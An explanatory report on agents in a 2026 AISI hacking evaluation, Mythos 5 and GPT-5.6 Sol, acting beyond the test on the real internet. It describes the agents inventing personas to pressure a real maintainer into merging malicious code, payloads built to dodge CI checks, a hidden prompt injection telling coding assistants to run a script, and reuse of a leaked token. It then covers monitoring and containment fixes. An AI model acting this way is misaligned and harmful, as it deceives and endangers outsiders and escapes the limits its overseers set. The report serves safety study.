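AISI also searched tests it had run before July for similar behaviour. By the time of its August report, it had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews.

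Finding no similar actions in the 40,000 older runs would be less reassuring than the number of runs might lead readers to expect. There are more than 300 times as many of them as in the July evaluation, but they contain only about 19 times as many messages, averaging about 100 per run. An agent that finishes or gives up after 100 messages has had much less time to run out of legitimate ideas than one still working a day later. AISI also says it already restricted network access in its evaluations other than the cyber ranges, so many of the older agents may have had no easy way to reach outside parties.

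AISI has not published any results from the audit. It described the audit as under way in its 4 August post, and SC Media described it as continuing later that month. When Järviniemi and colleagues summarised AISI's response to the incident in November, they mentioned stronger security, new monitoring and their own alignment study, but no outcome from the audit. AISI's statement that it had never seen deception like this before therefore means only that it had not noticed any earlier cases.

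A search of this kind can miss incidents, as Anthropic's July scan of past runs did. To save time, Anthropic relied on an "agentic search" by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, and scanning them revealed a fourth intrusion, which an early Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out that January. AISI would have the same problem if its list of past tests with internet access were incomplete, however good its scanner was.

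### What AISI counted as one action

AISI counted "distinct actions beyond the scope of the testing parameters". It added that the 19 cases clustered into a few connected behaviours and so were not separate incidents.

Each action in AISI's count can cover many individual steps. One Mythos 5 agent created 145 GitHub repositories, so AISI's total of 19 can't include each one separately. iTnews reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol agent registered accounts with six providers of domain-name and tunnelling services (a tunnel makes a program on a private machine reachable from the internet). The agent also got past four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep automated programs out. AISI recorded two actions in that run, though counting each registration separately would have given at least six. Risky Bulletin, citing OpenAI, describes the two as using a GitHub token that another agent had left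 behind and trying to hide exploits behind a public tunnelling service.

The less serious Mythos 5 cases were similar. They included the tunnels, the shared accounts and the appeal against GitHub's suspension. Gooding adds that the agent posed as a human in the appeal.

AISI's definition depends on what an agent did, regardless of what it believed. In reasoning that iTnews quotes, the Mythos 5 agent judged it more likely that GitHub was "genuinely real", but it still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. To count only attacks that agents knew were real, AISI would have had to determine what the agents believed, and it called its own evidence on that mixed.

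### The count by model

AISI reported ten affected runs and said that both Sol actions came from a single run, which leaves nine for Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The share of runs is better for comparisons than the number of actions because it depends less on where one action ends and the next begins.

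Forty-three runs is still a small sample. Assuming Mythos 5 had the same chance of going outside the test in each run, independently of the others, the 95% interval for that chance is 11% to 35%. This is roughly the range of underlying chances that fit the result reasonably well, calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The same calculation for Sol gives about 0.5% to 15%.

Those two ranges overlap slightly, but the gap between the models is probably not due to chance. If both models were equally prone to this behaviour, there would be only about a 2% chance of Sol accounting for no more than one of the ten affected runs.

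The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs, which is good evidence that they were less prone to them on average than Mythos 5. The runs provide little evidence about any single model, because the five averaged only about nine runs each, and a model exactly as prone as Mythos 5 would get through nine runs without an unsanctioned action about one time in eight.

### Why these are not general rates

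The 8% rate does not necessarily carry over to ordinary use, but *AISI's Agents Went Off-Script* (2026), a blog post by Hyrax, which sells code-review software, applies it to coding agents that run dozens of tasks a day and calls the result "a recurring event waiting for the right conditions".

The 8% depends heavily on how AISI divided its runs among the seven models. Mythos 5 made more than a third of the runs. If each model had made an equal number and behaved as it did in July, the overall share would have been about 3%.

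The 21% for Mythos 5 avoids that problem but combines very different kinds of behaviour. iTnews reports that four Mythos 5 runs used tunnels to expose attack tools to the internet, which is reckless but does not involve lying to anyone. The attack on the two developers happened in only one run of 43, or about 2%, with an interval from under 1% to about 12%. That figure is a better starting point for judging the risk that an agent will invent people to wear down a maintainer.

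AISI wrote that the 19 cases "primarily arose from a single sustained line of activity by one agent". Each of the nine Mythos 5 runs had at least one action, so no run can have had more than nine of the 19, which is less than half. Hyrax puts the worst run at seven but does not explain how it got that number. AISI's "primarily" makes more sense as a judgement of seriousness than as a count, and on that reading it is fair.

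The runs also influenced one another, although the interval above was calculated as if they were independent. In some runs, agents used the GitHub token that another agent had published to take over an account. The Sol run is the clearest example, because one of its two actions was using that token. Such runs were not independent tests of what an agent would do by itself, so the true uncertainty is wider than 11% to 35%.

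Gooding reports that the faulty prompt affected the two most serious Mythos 5 runs. AISI does not say in its post how many of the 43 Mythos 5 runs had that prompt, or how many of those stayed within the test. Without that breakdown, readers cannot compare how the model behaved when the task was solvable with how it behaved when the task looked impossible, which is the comparison that would matter most to a company deciding whether to use it.

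The rate also reflects the test conditions, which were a hacking task, an open internet connection and no cyber classifiers. In AISI's later simulations, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, which shows how much the rate can change with the set-up. AISI said in August that it could not yet tell how likely the behaviour was in other contexts.

### Attempts that failed

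AISI assessed each event's potential to cause real-world harm and ranked the pull request as the most serious, even though nobody merged it.

The code supports that ranking. Gooding describes three successive payloads, which included code designed not to run during continuous integration, the automated tests that many projects run on each proposed change. A project's own checks could therefore have passed the change without triggering the malicious part. Another component downloaded a further script after installation while making the installation look successful. Chaos Labs reports that the earlier versions could have compromised developers or users, but that the last version, which the agent was pressing a stranger to accept, relied on an address inside the cyber range and would not have worked anywhere else.

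A merged pull request would probably have infected few people at first, because the maintainer's software had only a few downloads per release. When Järviniemi and colleagues later asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, the model often argued that this low count meant he must be simulated, although many real hobby projects have almost no users. AISI was not responsible for the attack's limited reach, because the agent had chosen the project through a chance match of keywords and could just as easily have chosen a popular one.

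The Sol agent's attack also failed for a technical reason. According to iTnews, its server was built to exploit a known vulnerability on the range's target machine by answering domain-name queries. The server listened on a non-standard port, a numbered channel that no real system would use for such queries, so it never received any from outside the test.

### Actions that had limited effects

Some of the agents' code ran on other people's systems, in the container where Demir tested it and in GitHub's Dependabot containers. Gooding reports that AISI found no sign that anything escaped those Dependabot containers or compromised GitHub's underlying systems.

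AISI described such effects as limited and contained. That seems right, but in both cases the containment belonged to someone else.

The agents also created work for GitHub, whose staff had to help remove the repositories and notify users. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service. Demir spent time arguing with two invented people and for a while doubted his own judgement. AISI's technical report says that the attempts "were unsuccessful". They did fail in their final aim, but they deceived one person for a time.

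### What "no resulting harm" means

In the most careful reading of AISI's finding, which comes from Chaos Labs, the agents did affect the outside world, but AISI identified no downstream harm from what they did. That means AISI found no stolen credentials, infected users or lasting break-in. It doesn't count the hours GitHub and Demir spent on the matter, or being lied to, as harm. This is a normal way to assess a security incident, but it is too narrow for one whose main novelty was the deception of a real person.

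The package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI in the separate Anthropic test is an example of what AISI means by harm. Gooding writes that the package ran on 15 real systems and took credentials from a security company's automated scanner before PyPI removed it.

AISI wrote in its technical report, as quoted by Willison, that "to the best of our knowledge, no real-world harm resulted". SC Media calls the investigation behind this finding preliminary. AISI had reason to be cautious, because two of the agent's five file transfers carried malicious payloads and, Gooding reports, AISI could not establish whether the recipients had opened any of the five.

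The prompt injection is even harder to trace. The agent hid it in an HTML comment, which browsers do not display. A person looking at the bug report would not have seen it, but a coding assistant that fetched the report through GitHub's programming interface would have. In the comment, the agent addressed three such assistants by name (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor) and told them to download and run a script. AISI and GitHub notified the users the agent had interacted with, but a developer whose assistant had only read the page may not have been among them.

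Transcripts can also miss partial successes, because they record only what the agent did and what came back to it. A transcript would show malicious code stealing a password and sending it to the agent, but not the damage to someone's laptop if the code ran there and then failed to connect to the agent's server. To rule out such cases, AISI would have needed evidence from the machines of people it may not have been able to identify.

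Even so, the finding is probably correct. The targeted software had few users, the maintainer never released the malicious code, and AISI had contacted the parties it knew to be affected. The largest gap in the evidence concerns the file transfers, and two people could fill it by saying whether they opened the files.

### Why the margin was narrow

AISI called the margin narrow because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped the same behaviour in a more capable agent. The maintainer's refusal and the outsider's use of an isolated environment were both good practice, but neither was guaranteed.

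The other failures came from mistakes by the agents, such as the address in the last payload and the port of the Sol agent's server. These mistakes are not safeguards, because no person or system stopped anything, and a more capable model would be less likely to make them.

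## 4 August: the first public report and the responses to it

On Tuesday 4 August, a week after the alert, AISI published a blog post and a technical report on the incident. The security firm Irregular disclosed failures in its own tests the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), and OpenAI put out a statement covering both.

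AISI wrote the blog post for general readers. The technical report is 35 pages long and includes a catalogue of the 19 actions, extracts from the agent's reasoning, and the prompt, which is in an appendix. In a comment on Schneier's post, a reader called KC listed seven events that AISI recorded in the worst run. This list accounts for the figure that Hyrax gave without explanation.

Schneier called the prompt the most interesting part, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published theirs when they disclosed their own incidents. Without the prompt, outsiders would have had to take AISI's word for what the agents were allowed to do.

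### Whom AISI told, and when

AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, on the day of the alert, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, an article from the law firm Pinsent Masons. According to KC's summary, AISI also briefed the government's cyber coordination centre and CAISI, AISI's American counterpart.

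The companies whose models were involved may have waited longer to be told. KC wrote that AISI brought in the developers "promptly", but OpenAI says it was told on 3 August, six days after AISI had suspended access to GPT-5.6 Sol and one day before publication. The most likely reason is that AISI discovered Sol's part only when it reviewed the transcripts, since the first search had turned up a Mythos 5 run. Still, OpenAI could have used those days to check its other outside tests for the same problem. It didn't complain publicly and thanked AISI for its partnership, but it promised to establish "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes" with its testers. Neither AISI's post nor OpenAI's gives the date Anthropic was told.

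AISI told GitHub before publishing its report, and they removed what the agents had left behind. This was sensible, because publishing first would have sent curious readers looking for repositories that still held malicious code. GitHub later told Reuters, in a story that Carrier Management also ran, that it had suspended the agent's false personas under its policies on deceptive behaviour and hacking.

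### What OpenAI added

According to OpenAI's statement, the Sol agent used the access token it had found to check whether a machine inside the range was regularly contacting GitHub or another update service. If one had been, the agent might have been able to send it malicious code from outside. The Mythos 5 agent that attacked the network scanner relied on a similar idea. The Sol agent also tried to recover the account and get around GitHub's request limits.

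According to OpenAI, AISI counted the two actions as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the range and because the task did not require them.

OpenAI attributed the incident to test configurations and controls combined with the growing abilities of its models. It said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. OpenAI had let AISI run Sol without its classifiers, so it was partly responsible for checking the test conditions.

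### What AISI withheld and what it did not know

AISI replaced names with labels such as "PERSON_C" and "AGENT_GITHUB_A" and hid the keyword that had led the agent to the wrong project. Reuters called the result "truncated and redacted". AISI had good reasons for the redactions, because the developers and Demir had never agreed to take part in a test and some of them might not have wanted the attention. But the argument had taken place on a public page, and the names stayed out of the press for only 16 days.

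The institute added little in public that month. It declined interviews with *Scientific American* and referred Reuters to the technical report.

AISI said it was mainly unsure when, if ever, the Mythos 5 agent understood that it was acting against real people. SC Media reports that in its reasoning the agent sometimes recognised the real world and sometimes treated everything as part of the test. AISI (2026) later described the August report as a "first step" towards understanding the causes. In the October follow-up, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. The lack of good grounds makes this mistaken belief a weaker excuse. They also found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored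 Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic, too, concluded in October that the model's behaviour had been severe.

### Why the agents left the range

AISI listed four causes in its post, while Out-Law counts five possible factors in the technical report. The extra factor is probably the disabled classifiers, which AISI described in the post as central to what followed but did not list as a cause.

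AISI's first explanation was the agent's persistence. The agent was trying to solve the range, kept looking for another way in whenever one failed, and eventually tried ways that involved deceiving people. AISI stressed that it had never told the agent to deceive anyone. It had, however, told the agent in the prompt not to give up.

Persistence helps explain why the agent carried on after Demir exposed it, but it can't explain why Mythos 5 went outside the test so much more often than other models given the same kind of task. KC notes that Mythos 5 failed to capture the flag in every run where it took unsanctioned actions. This fits an agent that has used up its legitimate options, but it is weak evidence because failure and misbehaviour would tend to occur together anyway. An agent that finds the flag early ends its run and has less time to misbehave.

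The task was also hard, and a mistake by AISI made it harder. Gooding reports that the two ranges, DL-v1 and DL-v2, were versions of a scenario called "Doing Life", and that DL-v2 was the more difficult. An agent on DL-v2 that followed the DL-v1 prompt exactly had no permitted way in. AISI argued that near-impossible tasks push models towards "more transgressive" solutions.

The wrong prompt can explain why the agent looked for another way in, but it explains much less about the false reviewer or the rewritten code history, because an agent that believes a task is impossible can report that and stop.

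Some agents left the range even though their instructions were correct, so the prompt error was not the whole cause. But both of the most serious Mythos 5 runs had the wrong prompt, so the July runs don't show whether an agent with the right prompt would have invented a person to mislead a maintainer.

AISI treated open internet access and the lack of purpose-built monitoring as one cause, although they contributed in different ways. All 19 actions took place on the live internet, so a closed network would have prevented them. Monitoring would have affected how far the agents got. Internet access alone was not enough to produce the behaviour, because the agents in the other 112 runs also had it and stayed within the test.

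Ciaran Martin, who founded and ran the National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the lack of monitoring was the more important failure. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he objected to lumping the summer's incidents together. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had run tests with an accidental internet connection, and AISI had opened the connection on purpose. He said nobody was monitoring the agents in any of these cases: "You just don't test without monitoring." His argument is strongest for tests that need some internet access, because the tester can't close the network.

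The last cause AISI listed was the lack of any instruction about using the internet or manipulating people. According to SC Media, AISI suggested that prompts explicitly discouraging agents from deceiving real people might help.

The wording of such a rule would matter. According to iTnews, the Mythos 5 agent seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. An agent that believes this could follow a rule against deceiving real people and still send the same messages. A rule against contacting anything outside the listed networks would be better because it applies whatever the agent believes about the people there, but it still works only if the agent obeys it. AISI agreed that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits.

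Leaving the classifiers on might have blocked some of the malicious code, but they would have been less useful against a friendly comment from "Lena Brandt", which contained no hacking.

### The dispute over "no sandbox escape"

AISI stressed that no model had escaped its sandbox. Willison replied the next day that it was "entirely unsurprising" that the agents had started attacking real targets, given that there was no network sandboxing and the classifiers were off.

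AISI's statement is accurate if "sandbox" means the virtual machine around each agent. It indicates that the agents did not need to break any barrier to reach the internet. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face case got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI had to fix that flaw, whereas AISI had to change a setting.

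Whether an agent had escaped made no difference to the maintainer, who faced the same malicious code either way. The lack of an escape is also poor reassurance about AISI's precautions, because its agents could reach GitHub from the start without having to defeat any barrier.

AISI conceded part of Willison's case in its post, saying that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. However, Willison was talking about agents attacking real targets, while AISI called the behaviour new mainly because of how one agent treated people. Gooding writes that AISI, in its technical report, named deception of humans as the largest difference from the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. AISI also claimed only that it had not seen such behaviour before itself.

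The two positions are therefore mostly compatible. Anyone who gave a hacking agent an open connection should have expected it to interact with outside systems eventually, but that doesn't mean they should have expected it to invent a second reviewer.

They do disagree about whether AISI should have foreseen the danger. Willison's argument is stronger, because AISI's own study of cheating included a similar case and because people maintain most of what an agent can reach on GitHub.

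AISI also went too far in presenting the incident as a success for testing. It described this as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and said it had found the behaviour in a controlled evaluation. But the evaluation tested hacking ability, and the agent had already been deceiving strangers by the time AISI found out.

Irregular argued in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test. The firm also admitted that problems with internet access controls had caused most of its own incidents. Willison's criticism was about the absence of controls, so it does not conflict with Irregular's case for controlled access.

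### Loopholes, and who is responsible for them

After reading the prompt, Schneier concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them, like a genie that grants a wish literally. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, similarly told Scientific American that the incidents were comparable to "reward hacks", a long-known problem in which a system reaches its goal by a shortcut its designers never intended. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. She thought talk of agents "going rogue" could hide the human decisions behind an incident.

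Schneier is right about the text. The two developers' projects were on neither AISI's list of permitted targets nor its list of forbidden ones. But professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own networks, treat everything outside the agreed scope as forbidden, because breaking into a stranger's system is generally illegal. AISI had told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts, and an expert would not have seen much of a loophole. The agents also broke GitHub's terms of service, though not any rule that AISI had written into the prompt.

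Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming by AI models, focused more on the models. He told Scientific American that similar behaviour was appearing in models from several developers, even though the companies had "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent it, and he took this as a sign that the problem was hard to fix. But AISI found that Mythos 5 went outside the test far more often than the other models, which suggests that differences between models also matter. Hobbhahn was less critical of the test than Willison, calling it "good science and reasonable practice", but he agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

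OpenAI's spokesperson said that the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use, and Anthropic's called for stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments. Both points are reasonable, but neither quoted statement addressed why a model would lie to a stranger without being asked to.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, placed three recent incidents, including AISI's, at Level 2 on its own scale for loss of control over AI. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) described models breaking through boundaries they were meant to stay within. That description fits the Hugging Face attack better than AISI's test, where the boundary outside the virtual machine was mostly an assumption the testers had made.

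Experts paid more attention to the argument on GitHub after Reuters published Demir's side. All five experts Reuters consulted found the case particularly disturbing, partly because supply-chain attacks can spread so far. In 2020, one through the software company SolarWinds gave Russian spies access to US government networks. The security expert Maxie Reynolds was struck by how strategically the agent had tried to trick Demir, and called it "the future of social-engineering attacks". Demir said the experience had made him more sympathetic to calls for the leading AI companies to be cautious.

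### Suspicions of a publicity stunt

Out-Law reported that some commentators had wondered whether the incidents disclosed earlier by Anthropic and OpenAI were a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools. Constellation Research had also asked, in the headline of an earlier piece on Anthropic, whether the news was a "real worry or marketing", and its *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* links to that piece.

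The suspicion is understandable when a company announces that its own product is dangerously capable, but it fits AISI poorly. AISI does not sell the models, and it disclosed its own mistakes in the report. Demir and the archived GitHub messages also independently confirm the central events. AISI does benefit when people think its work is important, and that may have influenced how it framed the post, but it is not a reason to doubt that the attack happened.

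### Ministers, Parliament and the law

The political response in Britain focused on the AI companies. Two days after the disclosure, eWeek reported that the incidents had made it more urgent to decide whether Britain should require testing of advanced models before release, which is currently voluntary. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had already told Parliament on 8 July, more than two weeks before AISI's evaluation began, that legislation remained an option.

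On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked about OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies are still enough. She did not mention the incident at the government's own AI Security Institute a month earlier, which is surprising because the institute is central to the voluntary system she was asking about.

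Legal responsibility also got little attention. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, offered no view on whether AISI or the developers could be liable for what the agents did. One of Schneier's readers asked what gave such organisations the right to attack anyone, and hoped somebody would sue. Martin was wary of passing new laws after every incident, but thought clearer civil liability might help with failures in testing. He argued that people must answer for what agents do, because people create the agents and give them their tasks.

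Onwurah also asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and whether he thought they were adequate. The same questions could also apply to AISI, which took six days to tell OpenAI about its model.

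## August to October: the pause, the end of open internet access and the restart

While Onwurah was asking ministers about the rules for AI companies, AISI was working out how to make its tests safe enough to run again. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, it announced that most of the tests could restart.

### What stopped, and for how long

On 28 July, AISI ended the runs in progress. In its August post, AISI wrote that it had "stopped all related evaluations", which covers at least the comparison of DL-v1 with DL-v2. Out-Law News reported that AISI disabled all users' access to the models later that day, so suspending the models probably took longer than the hour in which the runs ended.

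The pause was broader than the shutdown on 28 July. AISI wrote on 1 October that it had "paused our highest-risk cyber evaluations" in response to the incident and had committed to strengthening its security before resuming them. It is unclear when the pause began, because AISI's August post mentions the stopped evaluations and the planned improvements but no wider pause. It lasted about nine weeks if it began with the shutdown, or about eight if AISI decided on it a week later.

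In August, AISI said it would treat internet access as something that "must be actively justified rather than a default". A team can still ask for a live connection, but now has to explain why the test needs one. In July, agents in the cyber ranges got an open connection as standard.

### What restarted

AISI wrote that it was "now able to resume most evaluation activity" that week, after finishing the first phase of its security work. That phrase covers more than the paused hacking tests, since AISI also runs many tests unrelated to hacking. The suspension of the models may explain the difference, because a team studying how Mythos 5 gives medical advice, for example, would also have had to stop if it could not use the model.

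Some tests stayed on hold, since only "most" had restarted. AISI said it had made all three changes it promised in August (tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and redesigned evaluations), but described them as part of a longer programme with work still to do. Tests that need fairly free internet access probably had to wait longest, because they are the hardest to make safe with the new controls.

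Several AISI teams worked on the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The changes covered AISI's technical defences and how it makes decisions about risk during an evaluation. The changes to decision-making matter because AISI had blamed itself for failing to revisit an old judgement about internet access, and new equipment alone would not prevent another failure like that. The NCSC's support does not imply that it approved the restart, and AISI itself announced that it had met its own conditions for restarting.

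AISI had detected its incident after the fact. In August, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that detecting incidents this way "will not be enough". His comments, published in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026), called for strong safeguards from the outset, real-time oversight and clear plans for responding to surprises.

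### Controls on the network

AISI wanted the "fine-grained network controls" it was adding to its cyber ranges to preserve as much realism as possible. Such controls usually block all connections by default and allow only those permitted by a rule, which can specify the destination and the type of traffic. Allowing the agents to reach only the range and a store of tools would have blocked the emails, the file transfers, the connection to Tor and the pull request.

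A network rule works the same way whether or not the agent knows who is real, so nobody has to interpret the agent's behaviour. Its weakness is that it allows bad uses of an approved site as well as good ones.

### The real-time monitor

AISI's monitor addresses that weakness by examining the agent's actions. AISI said in August that the monitor could "flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen".

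This is possible because AISI carries out its agents' tool calls inside a sandbox, as AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains. A monitor can therefore step in between the model's request and the action.

Flagging an action sends it to a person, who can use judgement, but if nobody sees the flag until morning, the agent can carry on for hours. The worst run in July lasted 34.5 hours, so it went through at least one night. Blocking doesn't need anyone to be awake, but each mistaken block interrupts a legitimate test and may change its result.

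A monitor that checked all 212,840 messages in the July transcripts and wrongly blocked only one in a thousand would have interrupted the evaluation about 213 times, or nearly twice per run. An agent that is repeatedly refused without explanation may also start looking for a way around the refusals.

Real breaches can also be very rare. Irregular said its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run and among many attacks the models were supposed to make. A reviewer who samples a few transcripts, or reads only the start of each, would almost certainly miss them.

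According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring published on 2 December, many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. AISI therefore has good reason to use a monitor without depending on it.

### Redesigning the tests

In its third commitment, on the exercises themselves, AISI said evaluators should assume that a capable model may try to act beyond its remit, and should limit in advance how far it could get. It was also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

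The second kind of check takes little effort compared with the trouble it can prevent. A tester can write out a known solution and run it in full, using only the machines and methods that the prompt allows. If anyone had done this with the DL-v1 prompt on DL-v2, the run would have failed at the entry point and exposed the mistake before an agent received the prompt.

Checking that tasks are solvable will not remove the pressure that AISI thinks pushed the agents out of the range, because a solvable task can still be too hard for the model attempting it. Tests of the most advanced models have to include such tasks, since a test that every model passes can't show the limits of their ability. The check removes one reason for an agent to leave the range, but the network controls still have to stop agents that try to leave for other reasons.

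### Three ways to get a tool

AISI had given agents open internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. In the redesign, it had to work out how much of that ability it could keep.

If an agent in a range needs a port scanner (a program that lists the services running on a machine), the tester can let the agent search the whole internet for one, restrict it to a short list of approved addresses, or keep a copy of the scanner inside the test environment.

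| Where the agent gets the tool | What this allows | What this prevents | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet | Any tool or advice, but also accounts, email, Tor and contact with strangers | Almost nothing outside the sandbox | Very little |
| Approved addresses | Whatever those sites offer, possibly including posting | Contact with all other sites | Moderate, because some tools and information are out of reach |
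| Local copy | Tools the tester has stocked | Direct contact with outsiders, if the store is secure | Highest, because the tester has chosen the tools in advance |

The list of approved addresses seems a sensible compromise except where it allows access to GitHub. A simple filter can't see inside the encrypted traffic, so an agent with that access could download the scanner and then submit another malicious pull request.

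A tester can get around this by sending the traffic through a proxy (an intermediate server) that decrypts and inspects each request and passes on only the acceptable ones. The proxy needs separate rules for downloads and uploads by Git, the software developers use to copy and update code. Git uses POST requests, the type of web request browsers use to submit forms, even when it downloads a project, so blocking all POST requests would stop many downloads along with the comments.

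Reading web pages can also leak information. AISI pointed out in April that agents may include sensitive details in their requests to outside services, because of a prompt injection or their own reasoning. An agent can put a password in the address of a page it requests, and whoever runs the site will receive it. Letting agents read but not write would therefore have done much more to protect the maintainer than to protect AISI's secrets.

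A local copy avoids most of these problems. The simplest kind is a disk of software that the agent can read but not change, but it contains only what somebody put on it in advance. Many organisations instead run a package server, which stores software and can fetch missing items from the internet when a user requests them. This is more convenient, but the server is also a program that the agent could attack.

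According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the company's agents compromised Artifactory, the package server they had been using to exchange messages, in early July and caused an outage. They then escaped their sandbox through a separate flaw in Artifactory. A local copy of the packages is safer than an open internet connection only if the tester treats the server holding it as a likely target.

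### What a test loses without the internet

Removing internet access tends to make a model look less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands. This is a problem for AISI, which runs these tests to warn the government about what attackers may soon be able to do. Irregular argued that without internet access, threat scenarios "lose fidelity". Irregular also has little time to prepare a library of tools for each evaluation, because it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run one, and that can involve thousands of simulations.

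Some tests are meant partly to measure how agents interact with the internet. AISI gave the example of studying how agents respond to hostile web content, and said that other tests require agents to browse documentation or work with code repositories. A local scanner can't replace those sites and services, so the tester would need to copy the relevant pages or build an imitation of the service.

An imitation can let a model recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A GitHub with only six users, for example, is a strong hint. The model may then behave differently than it would in ordinary work, and AISI warned in April that this threatens the validity of experiments.

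However, real internet access put outsiders at risk without reliably convincing the agents that those outsiders existed, which weakens this argument for it. The agents in July had access to the real GitHub, and Mythos 5 still often decided that the people on it were simulated. Irregular similarly found that models acting in the real world believed they were in a simulation.

For the July evaluation, a local store would have been the best choice because the target and the flag were inside the range, and the agents were supposed to use the internet only to fetch tools. The agents could not have looked up an unusual exploit halfway through a run, which a human attacker would certainly do. AISI could have allowed such lookups, with some delay, by having staff review requests for extra material and add it to the store.

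AISI could also measure the loss by running the same models on DL-v1 and DL-v2 under the new controls and comparing their progress with the July results. The comparison would be rough, because some of the July agents had the wrong prompt or used another agent's notes, but it would replace a general claim about realism with a number. If the scores hardly changed, few teams could justify an open connection for this kind of test.

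### Several barriers, and the model's restraint

AISI needs more than one of these controls because each fails in a different way. The network rules can't control what happens on an approved site, the monitor can miss an action, and a good test design only makes problems less likely.

Suppose the network controls fail to stop one harmful attempt in 100 and the monitor misses one in ten. If the two fail independently, only one attempt in 1,000 gets past both. If a single mistake disables both, the figure could be as bad as one in 100, the same as with no monitor. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that controls have to be "robust and independent of one another".

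Controls in a hacking test can easily lose their independence because they all rely on a definition of what is in scope. If AISI gave its monitor the same prompt as the agent, an error in that prompt would affect both, and the monitor might allow an attack on the wrong machine. It would be safer to keep the list of permitted targets separately and have someone outside the evaluation team check it.

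The model's own restraint is also a barrier, and in July it worked in the case of PyPI. But testers cannot rely on it, because how far a model will go is part of what they are testing. By the time they learn that it lacks restraint, someone outside may already have received the malicious file.

On 23 October, AISI wrote that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". It was also investigating why Mythos 5 had misbehaved. Better behaviour would make a breach less likely, but the environment must still prevent harm when a model behaves worse than expected.

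AISI wrote in August that "no organisation's defences remain sufficient indefinitely". The controls it finished in September would probably stop Mythos 5 from repeating what it did in July, since most of that behaviour needed only an unrestricted internet connection. It is less clear whether they would stop a model that attacks the controls themselves, as OpenAI's agents did.

### What Irregular changed

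Irregular's own incident began in a scenario it had built in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Its engineers invented a company name that turned out to match a real internet domain. Irregular had given the models the target's internal addresses, and in most runs they stayed there, but in a few they attacked the real site. They exploited its weaknesses, extracted credentials and got into a production database.

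The AISI agent made a similar mistake when it connected two developers to the range through a keyword and an email domain. Irregular now wants testers to recheck invented names before each run, because someone can register a matching domain after the scenario is written. Rechecking is worthwhile but would only partly have helped AISI, because an agent that treats one shared keyword as evidence can find a match for almost any name on a site as large as GitHub.

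Irregular also disabled the faulty evaluation and greatly expanded its manual review of what models do. It set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and planned a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with its customers. It argued that organisations should share transcripts under a framework agreed beforehand.

Irregular observed that most security systems protect an organisation from attackers, while few protect outsiders from the organisation's own agents. AISI's Tor alert was the first kind of system, but it happened to protect outsiders.

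AISI recommended three ordinary precautions to outside organisations: checking code from strangers carefully, joining the NCSC's free Early Warning service, and requiring suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate of basic security. Careful checking of code saved the project in July, but the other two precautions are of little use to someone who maintains a small program in their spare time.

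### Proposals for developers and guidance for testers

Eleven days after announcing the restart, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which focused on the companies that build the models. It followed a speech on 22 September in which the prime minister committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. AISI argued that AI had advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage it, and that risks were now emerging earlier, while models were still in development.

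The summer's incidents support that claim. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on an unreleased OpenAI research model, so any check at public release would have come too late. AISI had made the broader argument in August that harm may come from capable agents inside a research setting as well as from people misusing public models.

The proposals are voluntary, so developers can ignore them. AISI said that it did not seek to mandate requirements and hoped that good practice developed with the companies could later feed into formal standards. This approach suits AISI because it depends on the companies for access to their models.

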